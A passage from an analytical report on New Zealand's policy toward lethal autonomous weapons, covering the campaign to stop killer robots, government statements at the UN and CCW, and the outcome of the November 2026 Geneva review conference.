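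On balance, the campaign has a reasonable case for a law, though a more modest law than its talk of an "imminent threat to humanity" suggests. A New Zealand statute would limit the country's own purchases and joint operations, but would not affect the weapons that Russia or the United States builds. It would be easiest to pass now, while the Defence Force has one such weapon in service and has not organised itself around others.

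### The working group and the change of government

The government chose to consult rather than legislate. When Cabinet adopted the policy in November 2021, ministers noted that officials had already formed an informal cross-agency group to work out the details. In 2022 MFAT set up a working group, whose listed members were officials from MFAT, the defence ministry, the Defence Force and the police, and eight non-government members drawn from industry, academia, civil society and Māori. One of the eight was Marnie Lloydd, who had spoken for the New Zealand Red Cross at the campaign's 2015 forum. Neither Hughes nor Mary Wareham was a member.

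The group had an initial mandate of twelve months, and the ministry planned four one-day online meetings a year. Members were to test officials' assumptions and help them develop the government's position, which could have been a way to address the campaign's objections to the policy. But the group met only a few times before the ministry "pulled the plug" in 2024, according to RNZ's *Where does NZ stand on killer drones?* (2025). The ministry describes the meetings as "currently paused" and doesn't mention any work the group produced.

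By then a National-led coalition had taken office after the 2023 election. It did not appoint a disarmament minister, the kind of minister who had done most to produce the policy. RNZ reported that this was the second time a National-led government had downgraded the post since its creation in the 1980s. In March 2025 Todd McClay, an associate foreign minister, oversaw disarmament.

The new government reconfirmed the policy in January 2024, and four months later the ministry told the United Nations that New Zealand still sought binding prohibitions and regulation. It added that a "blanket ban" would not be constructive or gain broad support "at this time". This did not really address the campaign's position, because by 2021 the campaign had moved to supporting a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

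The ministry's wording in 2024 differed slightly from Cabinet's in 2021. Cabinet wanted to prohibit weapons too unpredictable or uncontrollable to meet "legal or ethical requirements", while MFAT's submission sought a ban on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law "and fail to meet relevant ethical requirements". Read literally, the new wording would ban only weapons that fail both tests, so it would not cover a weapon that was lawful but unethical. This may just be loose drafting, because the submission discusses ethical concerns at some length and mentions the dignity of combatants as well as civilians. Even so, the new wording did not address the campaign's main complaint, which was that the policy was weak on ethics.

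RNZ's *New Zealand continues to call for ban on war robots* (2024) reports that the briefing ministers received that January said New Zealand needed to preserve its access to technology relevant to national security and to "interoperability with security partners". The briefing also stressed the speed and accuracy that AI offers, along with the need for human oversight. A national ban on development or use would have been in tension with that advice.

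### The American declaration

In early 2024 New Zealand endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding statement that the US State Department had proposed the year before. The declaration does not ban any weapons, but states that endorse it affirm that military AI must comply with international law and that people must remain accountable for it within "a responsible human chain of command and control".

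The campaign saw this as the kind of delay it had warned about in 2021. In their April 2025 submission to the UN, Peace Movement Aotearoa and Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand called responsible military AI "surely an oxymoron". They said that states developing their own AI targeting and autonomous weapons were promoting the idea to undermine a binding treaty, and that New Zealand had signed "specifically to be compliant with US military doctrine".

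The ministry responds that it views voluntary initiatives of this kind as "interim measures on the path towards specific legally binding rules". In Geneva, a New Zealand diplomat was blunter, telling other governments that such initiatives were "not a substitute for new rules and limits", according to MFAT's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The government has a fair defence of its own conduct, because Cabinet had approved such measures in 2021 on condition that they did not prejudice binding law, and New Zealand kept asking for binding law after it signed.

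The United States, New Zealand's partner, wrote the declaration and was still resisting binding controls in November 2026, so it evidently does not regard the declaration as a step towards a treaty.

The campaign's claim about motive is harder to judge because its submission gives no evidence for it. The January 2024 briefing shows that ministers were thinking about interoperability, and New Zealand was selective about what it signed. RNZ reported that New Zealand did not endorse the outcome of either of the first two Dutch-led summits on military AI, although its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance did. It sent one person to the summits, compared with about half a dozen from Australia. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor who sits on a global commission on military AI, called this "surprising and disappointing" and said signing was "not a great ask". The government replied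 that such initiatives had multiplied and that it was concentrating on the United Nations and the American declaration. That choice is consistent with both a wish to please Washington and a small foreign ministry's attempt to save time.

### Closer work with American and Australian forces

More broadly, the campaign objects to what it calls a move "from interoperability to integration". Integrated forces share systems, so one country's sensors may feed another's weapons. A country with no autonomous weapons of its own can therefore become involved in its partners' use of them. The campaign submitted this argument the week the government published its 2025 Defence Capability Plan, its programme for equipping the armed forces. It cited the plan's ambition for New Zealand to be a "combat capable force multiplier with enhanced lethality", and said this meant closer integration with Australia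 and the United States.

Government documents support the campaign's account of the general direction. MFAT's *New Zealand* (2025), a submission on military AI from the same month, said that the Defence Force intended to pursue opportunities for AI to improve its operations and for "maintaining interoperability with its partners". RNZ reported that the Defence Force was helping the US Army test AI targeting from satellites that March in the Project Convergence exercise.

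The evidence on equipment is much weaker. The Defence Force received Vector Scorpion drones in December 2024, and the navy had been trialling an uncrewed vessel called Blue Bottle earlier that year, but both are surveillance craft. The Defence Force already had the drones when it listed the Phalanx as its only autonomous weapon in June 2025, so it evidently did not count them. It also said it was using AI only for research and trials, although RNZ had reported a year earlier that it used AI to launch decoys automatically when torpedoes or missiles attacked. The two accounts may differ only over what counts as AI. The Defence Force also told another requester that it had neither taken part in nor observed Autonomous Warrior 2024, an Australian-hosted exercise with uncrewed systems (NZDF, 2024).

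None of this breaks the 2021 policy, because Twyford had promised from the start that it would preserve interoperability. The campaign has a stronger argument when it says that integration could make the policy meaningless. The more New Zealand's forces depend on American systems, the harder it would be for a future government to join a treaty that the United States rejects. Twyford, by then Labour's disarmament spokesman in opposition, said in March 2025 that he saw no evidence that the government was making the issue a priority. McClay insisted that "New Zealand's voice is clear".

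The campaign has left little public record of how it monitors these developments. Its last press release listed on Scoop dates from February 2023, before the change of government, so the list has none on the policy's reaffirmation, the American declaration or the end of the working group's meetings. The campaign criticised the declaration in a three-page submission to the United Nations, which few New Zealand voters would see. Most of the detail about the armed forces has come from RNZ's reporters and from people who filed official information requests. The Defence Force removes requesters' names before it publishes its replies, so some of them may well be campaigners.

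## Work for a treaty at the United Nations and with the global coalition

Only states negotiate treaties, so a national campaign mainly lobbies its own government. The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has often timed its demands to coincide with diplomatic meetings. It complained about New Zealand's unclear position in August 2018, as delegates gathered in Geneva, and published its assessment of the 2021 policy shortly before a CCW review conference. It also writes directly to the United Nations and belongs to the global coalition Stop Killer Robots, which speaks at the meetings.

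Civil society groups can follow CCW meetings as observers. On 28 January 2026 the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, went over his changes to the group's draft text with observers online, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Chair of Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons holds informal consultations* (2026). The online format suits a small organisation far from Geneva.

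Access to the formal sessions is less secure. When a committee met in September 2026 to prepare for that year's review conference, Russia argued that the rules gave non-governmental groups no automatic right to speak in plenary. It said it would accept them if they kept to their specialities and made no accusations against member states, according to the machine-made transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). Those terms would make it hard for campaigners to argue that particular governments are blocking a treaty.

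At the General Assembly's informal consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025, New Zealand's government spoke once and Stop Killer Robots four times in the eight discussions that followed the opening, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, one of the New Zealand campaign's first supporters, spoke as an international body. Neither the New Zealand campaign nor Peace Movement Aotearoa is listed as a speaker. New Zealanders may still have attended with the coalition or helped to write its statements, but when the campaign outlined its involvement in the issue for the UN in April 2025, it mentioned no attendance at CCW sessions, General Assembly meetings or regional conferences. It described its job as supporting the global campaign and urging New Zealand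 to act at home and abroad.

The campaign makes its own case at the UN through written submissions. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed a resolution that led the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons. The campaign sent a submission, which he reprinted in his 2024 report. The New Zealand government, which the campaign was criticising, had co-sponsored the resolution and so helped create this opportunity. On 11 April 2025 the campaign sent a second submission, for a separate report on military AI, after discussing the contents with its member and supporting groups.

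### The argument of the 2025 submission

The campaign argues that existing law is inadequate. Peace Movement Aotearoa and Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand write that some states already use autonomy in applying force, and that governments disagree about how existing rules apply. Without specific new law, they expect more dangerous and less controllable weapons to spread. They also say that these practices have already produced gross violations of international law, which somewhat weakens the argument that existing law is inadequate. If strikes in Gaza broke existing law, the problem was enforcement, and a government that ignores current rules can also ignore new ones or refuse to sign them. A specific ban could still help, because it is easier to show that an army used a forbidden kind of weapon than that a commander misjudged the likely harm to civilians.

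As in 2024, the first demand of the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a ban on AI and autonomy in weapons that target people, and its second is meaningful human control. When the campaign listed the global coalition's three rules in 2021, the general duty of human control came first, and the bans on targeting people and on weapons that nobody can control followed from it.

The two versions differ mostly in emphasis, since both contain the same ban, but the difference would matter in a negotiation, where states trade one clause for another. A government that sees human control as the main point could drop the ban on targeting people and think it had kept the most important part of the treaty. The New Zealand campaign would disagree, because it considers that ban the treaty's foundation.

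The remaining weapons, such as those aimed at missiles or ships, would then have to be under human control. The campaign also wants states to be transparent about their decisions when they assess new or altered weapons with autonomous functions. New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT) and the campaign should be able to agree on this point, since the ministry complained to the UN in 2024 that states need not disclose the results of such reviews.

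The campaign also wants the treaty to cover AI that helps people choose targets. Its example is Lavender, an Israeli system reported to mark individual Palestinians as suspected militants. A person approves the target and someone else carries out the strike, so such software falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. The campaign sees it as part of a spectrum that runs through algorithm-generated target lists and sensor-based targeting to weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

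There is a good argument for treating these together. If software produces a hundred names overnight and an officer has an hour to approve them, the officer has 36 seconds for each. That is enough time to confirm that a name is on the list, but hardly enough to find out whether it should be. A treaty that dealt only with the final step would not restrict this practice, which the campaign blames for much of the killing in Gaza.

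The scope of the proposed treaty would be hard to set. The campaign wants it to cover systems that automate "significant decision-making in the use of force", and gives force deployment and target generation as examples. Armies use software for a great deal of planning, and negotiators would have to decide which uses were significant. The campaign also does not make clear whether it would ban target-list software or regulate it. It speaks of protecting people from attack by "any system utilising digital code and/or sensors", which, read literally, would rule out many ordinary guided missiles. It probably means something narrower, because the rule it then proposes refers to AI and autonomy.

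Finally, the campaign wants the rules to bind every coercive agency of the state, including police, border services, prisons and places of detention. This follows from its first principle, because if it is wrong for a machine to select a soldier for attack, it can hardly be acceptable for one to select a prisoner. But the demand fits poorly with the Geneva talks, because the CCW applies only to armed conflict. A treaty for police and prisons would have to rest on human rights law, and states would probably have to negotiate it elsewhere. The submission asks for a multilateral forum in which non-governmental groups take an active part and people already harmed by these systems can speak, but it does not insist that this forum be the CCW.

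### Why the campaign widened its focus

The campaign says it took up military AI in 2023 "as its perils became increasingly obvious". Its evidence comes mainly from Gaza. In April 2025 it pointed to Israel's use of AI-powered target suggestion over the previous eighteen months to strike many places in a short time. It also distrusted the emerging diplomacy on military AI, noting that the sponsors of the General Assembly resolution behind the new report included states that had armed Israel. It said the American declaration on responsible military AI had highlighted the risk of such technology spreading to countries that integrate their forces with those of its developers. If the campaign had kept to fully autonomous weapons, it would have had little to say about Gaza or the resolution.

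The global coalition has moved in the same direction but has kept its main demand narrower. Stop Killer Robots' briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) links military AI to serious harm to civilians in Gaza and Iran, but it asks states to negotiate a legal instrument on autonomous weapons. The coalition has taken up AI more broadly elsewhere, and its list of publications includes a statement to the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in June 2026.

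The coalition's approach looks more practical for the Geneva talks. By 2026 governments had spent years on a draft about autonomous weapons, and adding target-selection software such as Lavender would have reopened the question of its scope, with no sign that the most reluctant states would agree. The New Zealand campaign's version better addresses the harm that both groups describe, because a treaty confined to autonomous weapons could enter into force without affecting Lavender.

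### What New Zealand has said and sponsored

The government has followed the 2021 policy fairly steadily at the UN, under both Labour and National. It was one of 23 states behind a working paper (Argentina and other states, 2022) that urged the expert group to acknowledge that "the human element in the use of force" is central. It also co-sponsored the General Assembly's 2023 resolution.

At the expert group's first session of 2024, soon after the new government had reconfirmed the policy, New Zealand called for a new, specific ban on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, including those whose effects people cannot anticipate or control, and for regulation of weapons that can comply, according to MFAT. It also warned against restrictive definitions, since these might exclude later technology. The campaign prefers general rules to a list of banned models for a similar reason. At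 the second session, MFAT records, New Zealand repeated both proposals and said it had endorsed the chair's summary of a conference Austria held in Vienna that April.

United Nations records show that New Zealand was one of 16 states that put forward the 2024 draft resolution in the General Assembly, and one of 21 that put forward the next one in October 2025. The 2024 resolution set up the informal consultations of May 2025. In MFAT's *Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the UN Convention* (2024), New Zealand described these consultations as complementary to the Geneva talks. A year later, it called itself a "main sponsor" of the new resolution.

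In Geneva in September 2025, New Zealand was also one of 39 CCW members behind Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which thanked the expert group's chair and his team for their latest revision. That November it backed a joint working paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted on behalf of more than 40 states.

France and Germany also supported both of those documents. New Zealand's Five Eyes partners, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, supported neither, and none of them put forward the 2024 or 2025 draft resolutions. This is evidence against the idea that New Zealand simply follows the United States on autonomous weapons. It is not evidence against the campaign's complaint about closer military integration, which concerns what the armed forces do rather than New Zealand's diplomacy.

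The government's proposed ban remains narrower than the campaign's. Humanitarian law permits attacks on enemy soldiers, so a machine that reliably attacked only them would probably be regulated rather than banned. The government's test also has little bearing on police or prisons in peacetime, when humanitarian law does not apply. Some of New Zealand's fellow sponsors have gone further. In September 2026 Sri Lanka called for a treaty banning weapons that operate outside human control. It included systems that target human beings directly, but it is unclear from the transcript whether it meant all of them or only those that also break humanitarian law.

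Differences in wording between New Zealand's speeches are weak evidence of a change in its position, and none of the speeches withdrew any part of it. In early 2024 New Zealand said that a treaty should reflect relevant ethical concerns, but it did not repeat the point in its statement to the second session that year. In October 2025 MFAT's *2025 UNGA First Committee Cluster statement* (2025) called for "effective multilateral rules and limits", without using the words "binding" or "prohibition". The call took up two sentences at the end of a speech mostly about landmines, cluster munitions and other weapons. In September 2026 New Zealand said it was "high time" to begin negotiating "an effective, binding regulatory framework". It again did not use the word "prohibition", but this statement was also brief and covered two other kinds of weapon.

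### The review conference of November 2026

New Zealand made that September appeal two months before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which campaigners had treated as the time to obtain a negotiating mandate. The expert group had just adopted by consensus a report that included a set of elements for an instrument. New Zealand said that states should build on it and move "in a meaningful way" towards specific rules. France called the report a solid foundation and wanted a mandate to discuss a future instrument, which is more cautious than a mandate to negotiate one.

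The United States also praised the report, chiefly for advancing a common understanding of how existing humanitarian law applies. It wanted a mandate that would build on this work, and it regarded the CCW as the best forum. Russia said that the answer to problems with conventional weapons was full compliance with existing treaties, and offered to continue discussing "separate questions" about autonomous weapons. In November, therefore, everyone was willing to keep talking, but they disagreed about what the talks were for.

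The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November and ended after four o'clock on Saturday morning. Reuters' *Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. At the midpoint, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters. New Zealand's September position placed it with this majority. But the CCW has 128 members and decides by consensus, so a majority could not carry the decision.

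Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, Reuters reported. The September dispute over observers' rights had been an early sign of this. Much of the bargaining took place in private.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter from Geneva and plainly wanted a treaty, gives the most detailed account of how the text changed. He reports that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week, and that a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. By Friday night the proposed protocol had become an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate"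 and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and an hour and a half later the text no longer included either.

The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed part of this. He said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and the conference had settled on "elaborate", according to an AFP report that The New Indian Express published as *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). States agreed to elaborate an international instrument over the next two years but left open whether it would be legally binding.

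The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward, in a release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate" with no clear path to a binding instrument. A diplomat from a country that favoured new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing "but could have been much worse", which seems about right. States have moved from discussing the elements of an instrument to drafting one, with a time limit. They have also kept the option of a declaration instead, and any one state can still prevent a treaty.

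New Zealand had asked for negotiations and for binding rules, and the conference promised neither. The conference came closer to New Zealand's position on what a future text should contain. Thöni told AFP that the next stage should work out which weapons states can forbid under humanitarian law and which they can regulate. New Zealand had proposed much the same division in 2024. The New Zealand campaign's main demand, a ban on targeting people, does not fit that division because it would apply even where humanitarian law allowed the attack. To get the ban into the text, its supporters would have to persuade all 128 members, including several that would not accept the word "negotiate". Some observers and former military officials now say that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW, Reuters reported. Cabinet had agreed in 2021 that New Zealand would stay open to other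 forums.
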